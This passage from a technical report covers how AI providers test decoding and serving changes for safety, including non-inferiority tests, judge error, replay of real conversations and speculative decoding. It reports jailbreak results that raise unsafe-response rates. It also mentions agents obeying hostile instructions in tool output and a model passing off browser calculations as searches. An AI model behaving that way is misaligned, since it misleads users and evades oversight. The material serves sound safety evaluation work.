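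The guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan does and does not cover. In one, the plan allows software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to run on more phones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two such phones without a new submission. It needs a new submission for either using a heat-sensing camera or giving patients the software, which the FDA had authorised for healthcare providers. Similarly, a decoding plan would cover a temperature of 0.9, which is within the range in the table, but would not cover adding a selector or letting users set the temperature themselves.

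In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out an update listed in its plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Because of that change, the maker needs a new submission. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a change of judge. Latif and colleagues' results showed that two judges can disagree even about whether unsafe answers have become more or less common, so a provider that swaps the judge halfway through can no longer rely on its pass criteria.

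Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The original version used only the scans, while the new one also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement. The plan allowed performance to fall by up to 10 percentage points from that of the authorised version. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the software identified, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly ruled out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. These gains were too small to show that the new version was better, but the results did show that it was not worse by more than the allowed margin. The developers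 kept the original version as a fallback for patients without the extra data.

A margin of 10 points would be far too wide for refusals of dangerous requests, because it would let the rate of unsafe responses rise from, for example, 2% to 12%. A provider would have to set its own margin according to the potential harm, and might allow no new failures for the most dangerous requests.

In some respects, decoding settings suit such a plan better than medical software does. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A temperature range is easier to specify than the outcome of retraining, and an engineer can reverse a change of temperature in a minute. But three differences weaken the analogy:

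- The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer uses it. No regulator does that for a chatbot's decoding settings, so the approval would come from inside the company unless it commissioned an outside review.
- A device has a narrow purpose, and the people it examines are not trying to make it fail. A chatbot receives almost any request, and some users search for the setting and wording that defeat its refusals. Pass criteria that were adequate in January may not cover an attack that people discover in June.
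- A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product. A company that departs from its own internal plan may face no penalty beyond what its published commitments bring.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new conformity assessment of a high-risk system for changes that the provider defined during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. If a hiring-software company wrote only "we may adjust sampling settings", the Act would have to be read very loosely for that to exempt later changes.

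Few manufacturers have taken up the American scheme. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted the plans among AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had one, and public documents described all the recommended elements for only 72% of those, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify why so few manufacturers used the plans. Perhaps writing and testing a plan costs more than it saves unless a manufacturer expects frequent changes. Companies adjust decoding settings often, so a plan for those changes might pay for itself sooner.

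### Testing too much and too little

Fully retesting every change would remove the need to classify changes, but it would delay useful fixes, including fixes for safety. If a provider found that a lower temperature stopped a harmful behaviour, a month of capability tests would leave users with the worse setting for that month. At a 5% false-alarm rate, retesting 40 harmless changes a year would also trigger about two false alarms, and staff who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing may take less care over a real one. Specialists who can judge a biology evaluation are scarce, and their time is better spent on a selector than on a change of 0.1 in temperature.

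Using lighter responses for smaller changes also encourages people to stay just below the threshold. An engineer who knows that nine samples require a full reassessment and eight do not will propose eight. A provider can limit this by basing the heavier responses on the kind of change, rather than its size, wherever possible. Any new selector or user control should trigger a heavier response, whatever its size. Numerical limits are still useful for temperature and effort, but the provider should measure them from the signed-off configuration, and the requester should not decide which response applies. Reviewers should be free to require a heavier response than the procedure specifies, but not a lighter one. This will occasionally lead to an unnecessary test, but that seems acceptable because it removes the main incentive to argue that a change is immaterial.

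The other choice is whether to test a range of settings at sign-off or test each change as it comes up. Suppose a safety test uses 500 prompts with 20 draws each, or 10,000 responses. Covering four temperatures at each of three effort levels takes 120,000 responses, the same as testing twelve later changes one at a time. This is feasible, since Prasad and Pal collected about 322,000 responses for a research paper. Testing the range in advance also lets a provider make later changes immediately, and the tests are less open to pressure because nobody has a particular change to defend yet.

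However, evidence from a range test goes out of date when the provider changes the system prompt or attackers find new methods, and much of it may concern settings that nobody uses. Adding three truncation rules to the grid would also triple the number of responses to 360,000, and no grid can include a selector that the provider has not built. A range test suits temperature and every effort level on sale, because providers adjust these often and the possible values are known. Selectors, merged answers and new multi-agent modes are better tested one by one.

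### Approval and rollback

The more a change could affect safety, the more independent its approver should be of the team that wants it. The engineers who run the servers can reasonably approve an equivalence check, since it compares a measurement with a tolerance that someone else has set. They shouldn't accept a weaker refusal result to save money. If a targeted test fails, the requester can withdraw the change, reduce it or ask for a full reassessment, but can't rerun the test until it passes.

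Rollback needs a looser rule because speed matters more. The sign-off evidence already covers the signed-off configuration, so any on-call engineer should be able to restore it without a new test and inform the safety team afterwards. Under this rule, Anthropic's return to high effort in Claude Code would have needed only a log entry, as long as high effort was the level Anthropic had assessed. An earlier configuration that never had a sign-off does not qualify.

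An engineer also has to restore the whole configuration when rolling back a change. The *Sampling Drift* post describes a team that rolls back a prompt, finds that the fault persists and does not think to check the sampler. It recommends storing the model, the prompt and the sampling settings as one version, so that a rollback restores all three. If the provider has replaced the weights since the last sign-off, the old temperature has not been tested with the new weights.

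In an emergency such as a shortage of computing power, a provider might need to lower the default effort within the hour to keep its service running. It could allow this if an engineer can reverse the change at once and the change expires after a fixed period, such as three days, unless it has passed a targeted test by then. Adding a selector or opening a control to users is hardly ever urgent enough for the same treatment. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider in advance whether they will have criteria and a plan for rolling back an update. For a decoding change, the criterion might be a specific rise in the rate at which output filters block replies. Rollback can't undo the harm from replies that users have already received, so a gradual rollout is useful even when reversal takes only a minute.

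### When another company runs the model

These approval rules do not bind a third-party host that downloads the weights. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see or roll back the host's settings, and the host has usually seen little of the safety evidence. Customers may not know the settings either. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model it tested. The developer's documentation for one, Kimi K2.5, lists the temperature as fixed. The gateway that passed on the requests did not report the value the server applied, so the researchers could not tell what temperature that model ran at.

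A host can also drift from a developer's intended settings by using the same settings for every model. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, followed each developer's recommendation and used a temperature of 1.0 for the Gemini, GPT and GPT-OSS families and 0.6 for the others. A host that applied a default of 1.0 to all of them would run the second group well above the recommended value, even though no one had decided to change a setting.

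The host should work through the five questions itself, starting from the developer's published settings. If the developer has published an evaluated range, the host can stay inside it and use an equivalence check to confirm that its engine behaves like the developer's. If not, the host cannot know whether the developer's evaluation covers its settings, and it needs a targeted test before it opens the service. A small host will rarely have the experts for a full reassessment, so it should not add a selector to a model with potentially dangerous capabilities unless the developer or an outside evaluator can do that work.

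Developers need a broader sign-off before they release weights, because afterwards anyone can use any temperature, number of samples or selector. The sign-off should cover the whole range of settings that a user could reach, including repeated sampling with a selector built to find forbidden answers. A developer can also ask its official hosting partners to report changes in settings, similar to how companies under METR's sample policy seek information from licensees and downstream providers when their own monitoring falls short. This works only with hosts that want the developer's cooperation. A business that buys access from any other host can specify every setting in its requests and rerun a small set of refusal tests on a schedule, which may reveal unannounced changes.

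## Testing a changed setting against the signed-off one

Most of the example changes in the last section called for a targeted safety regression test, which compares the new configuration with the signed-off one. Suppose a provider wants to raise a chatbot's default temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. Its safety team would work in this order:

1. State the question and fix the margin, the largest rise in the unsafe-response rate that the provider will accept.
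2. Choose the prompts.
3. Run both configurations on the same prompts, at about the same time and through the same software.
4. Draw several replies to each prompt under each configuration.
5. Have a judge label the replies without knowing which configuration produced them.
6. Analyse the results prompt by prompt.
7. Decide, using a rule written down in step 1.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar routine. A frozen set of tests runs automatically when the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the document collection changes, and engineers compare the results with stored baselines. Decoding settings are not on that list but should be. Step 3 also requires more than a stored baseline, because the judge or the serving software may have changed since the sign-off.

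### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, the analyst assumes that the two configurations are equally safe and looks for evidence against that. A small test seldom finds any. If 4 of 200 replies are unsafe at a temperature of 0.7 and 8 of 200 at 1.0, the observed rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.24). The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 4.8, so the team still can't tell whether the new setting is less safe.

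Medical researchers have often mistaken a nonsignificant result for proof of equality. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

In a non-inferiority test, the analyst starts from the opposite assumption, that the new setting is worse by at least the margin M. The setting passes only if the data rule that out. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual method, which is to calculate a two-sided 90% confidence interval for the difference. The setting passes if the upper end of the interval for the rise in unsafe replies is below M. A setting whose true rise is exactly M then has about a 5% chance of passing. An equivalence test is stricter and requires the whole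 interval to lie between −M and +M. According to *Through the looking glass*, researchers use it to compare generic drugs with the originals. The non-inferiority test is usually the right one for a changed setting because a provider has no reason to reject a setting for reducing unsafe replies.

The team has to choose M before it sees the data. One experiment in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had no margin, so the paper treats intervals that include zero as showing no detectable effect, which is a weaker finding than equivalence.

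The lung-scan software described earlier had a margin of 10 percentage points, which is not unusual in medicine. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points and a minimum of 0.5 among the 58 trials that stated their margins as a difference between two rates. For a chatbot with an unsafe-response rate of 2%, even a margin of 0.5 points allows the rate to rise by a quarter, which means up to 5,000 more unsafe replies per million requests like those in the test.

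### How many prompts

Suppose the signed-off rate p is 2%, M is 0.5 points, and the team accepts a one-sided error of 5%. It also wants 80% power, meaning that a setting that truly changes nothing should pass four times out of five. If the two configurations answer different prompts, each needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / M² ≈ 9,700 responses

The two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the error rate and the power.

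Running both configurations on the same prompts can reduce this number. Prompts that get the same label twice add nothing to the difference, so only the discordant pairs matter, those with one safe reply and one unsafe one. If D is their share of all pairs,

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² · D / M²

With D at 1%, the team needs about 2,470 prompts by a simple approximation. A more cautious formula, of the kind in the dental trial protocol *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, gives about 3,700 because it allows for the extra discordant pairs that a real rise would cause. Both figures assume that the change is harmless. If it raised the rate by 0.2 points, which is within the margin, the simple formula would give about 6,900 prompts for the same power.

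The saving from pairing also depends on the same few prompts accounting for most failures under both configurations. If every prompt instead had the same 2% chance of an unsafe reply, 3.9% of pairs would be discordant and the paired test would again need 9,700 prompts. A team can estimate D in advance by running the signed-off configuration twice on only a few hundred prompts.

Of the N prompts, let b be the number that go from unsafe to safe and c the number that go from safe to unsafe. The measured rise in the unsafe rate is (c − b)/N, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/N. The table applies the decision rule to three invented results.

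| Prompts | b | c | Measured rise | Upper limit | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test, M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,470 | 12 | 13 | 0.04 points | 0.37 points | No significant difference | Pass |
| 2,470 | 9 | 16 | 0.28 points | 0.62 points | No significant difference | Fail |
| 25,000 | 100 | 150 | 0.20 points | 0.30 points | Significant rise | Pass |

A team relying on the ordinary test would approve the change in the second row and might reject the one in the third, although the third result is stronger evidence that the rise is small.

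*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design to test a real serving change in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or "experts". Providers can run fewer experts per token to save time. This changes the model's probabilities rather than how the software samples from them, but the same test suits both kinds of change. The researchers sent each model the same 472 harmful requests with the full and the reduced number of experts. Under a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, the reduction raised Qwen1.5-MoE's unsafe-response rate from 46.6% to 65.0%. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than two points, so a provider that checked only accuracy would have missed the rise in unsafe responses.

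They also reran the unchanged models in the same configuration but with the prompts in a different order. Across 84 such comparisons, the rate moved by up to 2.75 points. Any team should do the same, because if two runs of the same configuration differ by more than the margin, the test is too noisy to use.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then tested a remedy on 889 new requests, having decided on the analysis before they generated any replies. With the remedy, three models still showed rises of 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points, all below the 3-point margin. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had the 2.6-point rise, still failed because the data did not rule out a true rise of more than 3 points.

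A team that runs several tests has to decide beforehand how to combine the results. If a setting must pass separate tests on weapons, self-harm and fraud, requiring all three doesn't make a false pass more likely. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a harmless change passes all three only about half the time. Allowing repeat attempts does make a false pass more likely. A setting whose true rise equals the margin has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

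### Several replies to the same prompt

A single reply is a weak basis for judging a prompt. Larsen found that one reply matched the result from all 20 runs only 92.4% of the time, and recommends at least three replies per prompt. But twenty replies to one prompt provide much less evidence than one reply to each of twenty prompts, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how far failures cluster by prompt. It is the variance of the prompts' failure probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average rate. With m replies to each of N prompts, the effective number of independent replies is

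N·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The three invented models from earlier all had an unsafe-response rate of 10% on 100 prompts with five runs each. If every prompt fails a tenth of the time, ρ is 0 and the 500 replies are equivalent to 500 independent ones. If 20 prompts fail half the time, ρ is 0.44 and the replies are equivalent to 180 independent ones. If ten prompts always fail, ρ is 1 and the replies are equivalent to 100 independent ones, one per prompt.

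The easiest correction in a paired test is to reduce each prompt to one number. If a prompt draws 2 unsafe replies out of 20 at the old setting and 5 out of 20 at the new one, its difference is 0.15. The analyst averages these differences and calculates the standard error from their spread across prompts. Groups of related prompts also need to be treated as units. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) resamples whole families of items instead of single rows, because many of its test items are translations or rewordings of one original request.

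Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only chance variation. If all the discordant pairs in the 2,470-prompt test were due to chance, five replies per prompt would cut the requirement to about 500 prompts, but the team would still need all 2,470 if the pairs came from prompts whose behaviour had really changed. Replies that time out or fail leave some pairs incomplete, and dropping those prompts is risky if one configuration fails more often than the other. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for handling incomplete pairs.

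### When no reply fails

For the most dangerous requests, the team hopes to see no failures, but seeing none doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Zero failures in 3,000 trials is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in ten million responses. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

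Even that bound covers only what the team sampled, so if all 3,000 trials used the same prompt, it doesn't apply to other wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 19%.

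### What to put in the test

Borderline prompts are the most sensitive to a change of settings. In Larsen's experiments, prompts that the model complied with more often also switched more often between refusal and compliance, while requests containing obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others. A test of only blatantly dangerous requests could therefore miss a real change.

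Some prompts chosen because they failed before did so by bad luck and will do better next time under any configuration. Comparing new results with the old ones would therefore make even a harmful change look like an improvement. Running both configurations afresh avoids this. A test set with many borderline prompts also exaggerates the effect on ordinary use. Suppose such prompts make up half of the test but only 5% of the harmful requests in real traffic, and the new setting raises their unsafe rate by 4 percentage points without changing the rate for other prompts. The average rise is 2 points in the test and 0.2 points across harmful requests in traffic. The team should report both figures, since an attacker will look for the borderline cases.

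Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a computer process, show whether the model has started to refuse too much. They also help explain a fall in unsafe replies. A model that has become more cautious may refuse more of these prompts, while one that can no longer write coherently will answer them with gibberish.

A service that holds conversations or acts as an agent needs more than single-question tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long, adversarial conversations about mental health and self-harm, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. Other tests measure whether an agent destroys a user's files or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output. The analysis should treat each whole conversation or task as one unit, because the replies within it depend on each other.

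When added selection or effort calls for dangerous-capability tests as well, the team has to check whether the new score is too close to a danger threshold. A non-inferiority margin on refusals can't show this.

A poor test can pass a harmful change. If every prompt is so easy that any configuration refuses it, the measured rise will be zero whatever the setting does. The team can guard against this by including a third configuration known to be less safe, such as the version of the model that rarely refuses. If the test doesn't show that configuration to be worse, a pass is not evidence that the new setting is safe.

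### Judge error

Suppose a judge detects a share a of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is p, the measured rate is

a·p + f·(1 − p)

With p at 2%, a at 90% and f at 1%, the measured rate is 2.8%. If the judge's accuracy is the same under both configurations, its errors shrink the measured difference slightly and do little other harm. They are a bigger problem when the new setting changes the style of the replies and this changes the judge's accuracy.

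| | True unsafe rate | a | f | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-off setting | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| New setting, no real change but more rambling replies | 2% | 90% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| New setting, more unsafe replies but vaguer ones | 3% | 60% | 1% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's errors create a false rise of more than half a point, and in the third they mask a real rise of a full point. Blinding the judge to the configuration prevents bias from that knowledge, but not these errors. Blinding is also imperfect when the change is to reasoning effort, because the length of a reply may reveal the configuration.

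Human labels can show how much of a measured change comes from the judge. In the *SafeStart* experiments, two people labelled 587 replies without knowing the configuration. For two of the models under the jailbreak, these included both replies to every prompt on which the judge's label had changed. The judge had measured a rise of 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. By the annotators' labels, the rise was 17.0 points if partial help counted as unsafe and 13.6 if only clearly harmful replies did. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, counting only clearly harmful replies reduced a significant rise of 6.6 points to a non-significant 2.5.

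Such checks require little reading in a paired test. If the two labels differed for 1% of 2,470 prompts, people would need to read about 50 replies, two for each prompt. They should also read a random sample of pairs whose labels agreed, because the hidden rise in the table would consist largely of unsafe replies that the judge had labelled safe.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. Islam and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.586 between two of them, lower than the 0.666 between their judge and their main annotator. The classifier Llama Guard 4 agreed with the judge barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.014). A team testing in a language other than English should therefore check a classifier against human labels before relying on it.

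### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts are rarely typical of what users send, and models often recognise them as tests. OpenAI now also replays real conversations, a procedure Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real traffic in the same way to see how accurately the replays had predicted the model's behaviour.

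OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and its typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least that factor, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all the traditional tests.

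The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The replayed rates still differed from the real ones, so changes in what users asked could not be the main problem. They suspect the cause was their sampling software, which differed from the software that served real users, and say they have since fixed this.

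The published replay experiments changed the model, but a provider could use replay to compare settings by keeping the weights and generating the next reply twice, once with the signed-off settings and once with the new ones. It should compare these replies with each other rather than with logged replies, because a difference between the replay pipeline and the one that produced the logs could look like an effect of the settings. Using the same pipeline for both sets should cancel out much of that error.

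The test requires many replies because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies. Ruling out a 50% increase in that rate takes about 78,000 replies per setting, with the same error rate and power as before and assuming pairing does not reduce the sample size. For self-harm content, which appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, it takes about 1.3 million per setting.

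OpenAI says the practical limit of its method is one case in 200,000 messages, and that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. The replay generates only one reply, so it doesn't show how a conversation might develop afterwards. The ChatGPT study left out API and business customers, as well as conversations with attachments. OpenAI also replayed 120,000 coding-agent sessions from its own staff. It used another model to imitate the tools, because an untested agent acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

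Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large change but not to apply a margin of half a point.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Several groups have looked for ways around the 3/n limit. Angell and colleagues first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

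Their remedy is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from this altered version q, and weight each one by how much less likely the real model p is to give it:

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x) is 1 if the judge classifies the answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model would give it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In principle, a developer could reweight the same answers for two temperatures, because it can calculate how likely each answer is at either one. The estimates would become unreliable if the altered model rarely gave the harmful answers that contribute most to the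 failure rate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that makes failures common by reversing the effect of safety training, measures the failure rate in that altered state, and extrapolates back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled replies, the method could estimate rates of around one in 100,000. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. That is accurate enough to help distinguish a tiny risk from a small one, but too coarse to show that a rate has risen by a quarter.

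Measuring failures at a high temperature and extrapolating to lower ones would not be reliable for the same purpose, because no smooth curve would predict the sudden jump in compliance that truncation caused in the burglary example.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the bad behaviour, convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Each tenfold increase in prompts then changes the worst probability to its square root, so the forecast is 10% for the worst in 10,000 and about 32% for the worst in 100,000. In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86%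 of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of tests, the forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A developer could make one forecast for each setting and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

The first two of these methods need the model's weights or at least its token probabilities. Jones and colleagues' method can work from replies alone, but they mostly used token probabilities because sampling each prompt many times takes a lot of computation. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only replies, and it produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. Those estimates were for excessively long output, not harmful help. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results do not show how often users would see the behaviour.

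### Releasing the change in stages

A staged rollout limits the damage from failures that testing missed. The provider might give the new setting to its own staff, then 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and everyone. It should assign users at random and keep each user on one setting, with a comparison group of equal size on the signed-off setting. A news event or a newly published jailbreak will then affect both groups.

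Suppose the service produces ten million responses a day, and the new setting causes a serious failure in 0.1% of them, the highest rate that 3,000 clean trials allow. Releasing it to all users at once would cause 10,000 failures on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about 100.

The provider should write its stopping rules before the first stage. One confirmed case of serious help with a weapon should be enough to stop the rollout, regardless of the statistics. More common problems need a numerical rule. If output filters normally block 0.2% of replies and each group produces 100,000 replies a day, each group will have about 200 blocks a day, and the difference between the groups will typically vary by about 20. A rule that stops the rollout when the new setting has at least 60 more blocks in a day than the old one would give a false alarm about once in 700 days.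 It would detect a true 50% rise on the first day about 96% of the time. Heavy users send many related requests, so the real variation will be larger, and the provider should estimate it from the differences between users. The rule can be sensitive, because a false alarm does little harm when an engineer can restore the old setting in a minute.

The provider should move to the next stage only when the upper limit on the rise is below its margin. The absence of an alarm is not enough, for the same reason that "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety. After a week with 1,400 blocks in each group, the upper limit would be a relative rise of about 6%. If the team wants to check five times and expand after any check that succeeds, it can use a one-sided error of 1% at each check to keep the total error below 5%.

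Filters make the same kinds of mistake as judges and may miss harmful replies produced by a new setting. A blind judge should therefore also label a random sample of unblocked replies from both groups. Some problems appear only after users have had time to discover what the new setting lets them do. Williams and colleagues measured real traffic from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. A similar wait at the 10% stage would give attackers some time to try the new setting while most users were still on the old one. If a stopping rule is triggered, an engineer restores the signed-off configuration, and the safety team adds the prompts that caused the failures to the test set for the next attempt.

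## Checking changes that are meant to leave outputs unaltered

Many changes to serving software are meant to be output-preserving, making the service faster or cheaper without altering the probability of any output. These changes need only the equivalence check described earlier, since no provider could run a paired refusal test and a staged rollout every time an engineer updates a graphics driver. The check is still necessary because an approximation, a rounding difference or a bug can unintentionally change what the software samples.

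### Speculative decoding

A large model normally needs a full pass through its weights for each new token. Speculative decoding saves some of these passes by letting a smaller model guess ahead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, describe the standard version:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model scores all five positions in a single pass.
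3. The software goes through the drafted tokens in order. If the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the remainder, which is max(0, p − q) for each token, rescaled to sum to 1.
5. If it accepts all five tokens, it draws a sixth from the large model's own probabilities.

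Suppose the large model refuses the plain burglary request with probability 0.98. The draft model is less carefully trained and would refuse it with probability 0.7.

- The draft model proposes refusal 70% of the time. Here p is larger than q, so the software always accepts. This contributes 0.70 to the probability of refusal.
- The draft model proposes compliance 30% of the time. The software accepts with probability 0.02/0.3, or one in 15, which contributes 0.02 to compliance.
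- In the remaining 28% of cases, the software has rejected a compliant token. Only refusal has p above q, so the replacement is always a refusal, which contributes 0.28.

The service refuses with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02, exactly as the large model would alone. The same argument works for any vocabulary. Accepted drafts give each token a probability of q · min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, so it cancels the rescaling in step 4, and replacements add exactly max(0, p − q). The total is

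min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

The proof assumes that p already includes the service's temperature and truncation. If an engineer forgot to apply a top-p of 0.95 to the large model's scores, the method would reproduce the wrong distribution, and compliance would be 2% instead of zero.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether the guarantee holds in practice. The experiments used small Llama and Qwen models on vLLM, with a core set of 16,783 samples and an expansion of 48,072. In the expansion, 44,066 samples had a matching run for comparison. The other 4,006 came from a 70-billion-parameter model that Kadadekar never ran without speculative decoding, so they show only that its refusal rate was plausible.

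In one part of the core set, 267 of 2,859 outputs differed from what the large model wrote alone, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Ten of these differences, or 0.35% of all comparisons, changed the safety label. The toughest test used a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model, but the service's output was identical with either one across 4,006 samples. This is expected in theory, because at temperature 0 the software should keep a drafted token only if it is the large model's first choice. The test confirmed that vLLM rejected the other tokens.

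Switching the arithmetic to a number format with fewer significant digits changed roughly half of the outputs, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 percentage points. Kadadekar considers the rates equivalent within a 3-point margin. However, the comparisons for individual model pairs could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points, so this part of the study is stronger evidence against a large shift than against a small one.

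### Relaxed acceptance rules

The proof no longer applies if the software accepts drafted tokens with a probability higher than min(1, p/q). Several variants do this for extra speed. The simplest, LossySD, adds a constant ε to the acceptance probability. With ε = 0.1, the software would accept the compliant token in the burglary example one time in six instead of one in 15, and compliance would rise from 2% to 5%.

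Zhang and colleagues tested six such variants at temperature 0, each over a range of strictness settings. The table shows how much of the large model's advantage over the draft model each variant kept, where 100% matches the large model and 0% matches the draft model. The first figure in each pair is for Qwen3-8B and the second is for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variant | When it accepts a drafted token | Resistance to jailbreaks | School mathematics |
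|---|---|---|---|
| LossySD | With a higher probability than the exact rule | 70.8%, 69.3% | 92.5%, 87.8% |
| BiLD | When the draft model is confident and the large model's probability is not too low | 67.4%, 56.8% | 94.5%, 90.3% |
| SpecCascade | When a separate rule favours the draft model over the large one | 56.6%, 65.1% | 83.1%, 85.5% |
| FSD | When the two models' probabilities are similar enough | 92.7%, 61.0% | 94.0%, 94.5% |
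| FLy | When it is the large model's first choice, or the large model's uncertainty permits another | 82.6%, 75.2% | 95.1%, 91.5% |
| MARS | When it is the large model's first choice, or a close second | 99.3%, 81.7% | 99.8%, 99.6% |
| Exact method | With probability min(1, p/q) | 101.9%, 90.9% | 100.0%, 97.6% |

Across the six variants, the jailbreak success rate rose on average from 10.5% to about 26% for Qwen and from 8.5% to about 34% for Llama. Math accuracy fell by only about three points in each model.

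In the last row of the table, jailbreaks succeeded against Llama about 16% of the time with the exact method, instead of 8.5%. The test had only 200 prompts, and rounding, judge errors or a software fault could each explain the gap. But a provider can't dismiss such a result just because the algorithm is provably exact, since the proof doesn't cover the implementation that serves users.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why safety suffers first. They prove that the change in any score is at most a sum over token positions, where each term is the distance between the actual and intended probabilities multiplied by the most that a single token choice can change the expected score. For harmful requests, the opening tokens matter most because they usually decide whether the reply becomes a refusal. The remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule at the start of a reply and then relaxes it, either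 gradually or all at once. It reduced the success of attacks by up to 92.4% compared with the relaxed variants and kept 99.8% of their speed-up.

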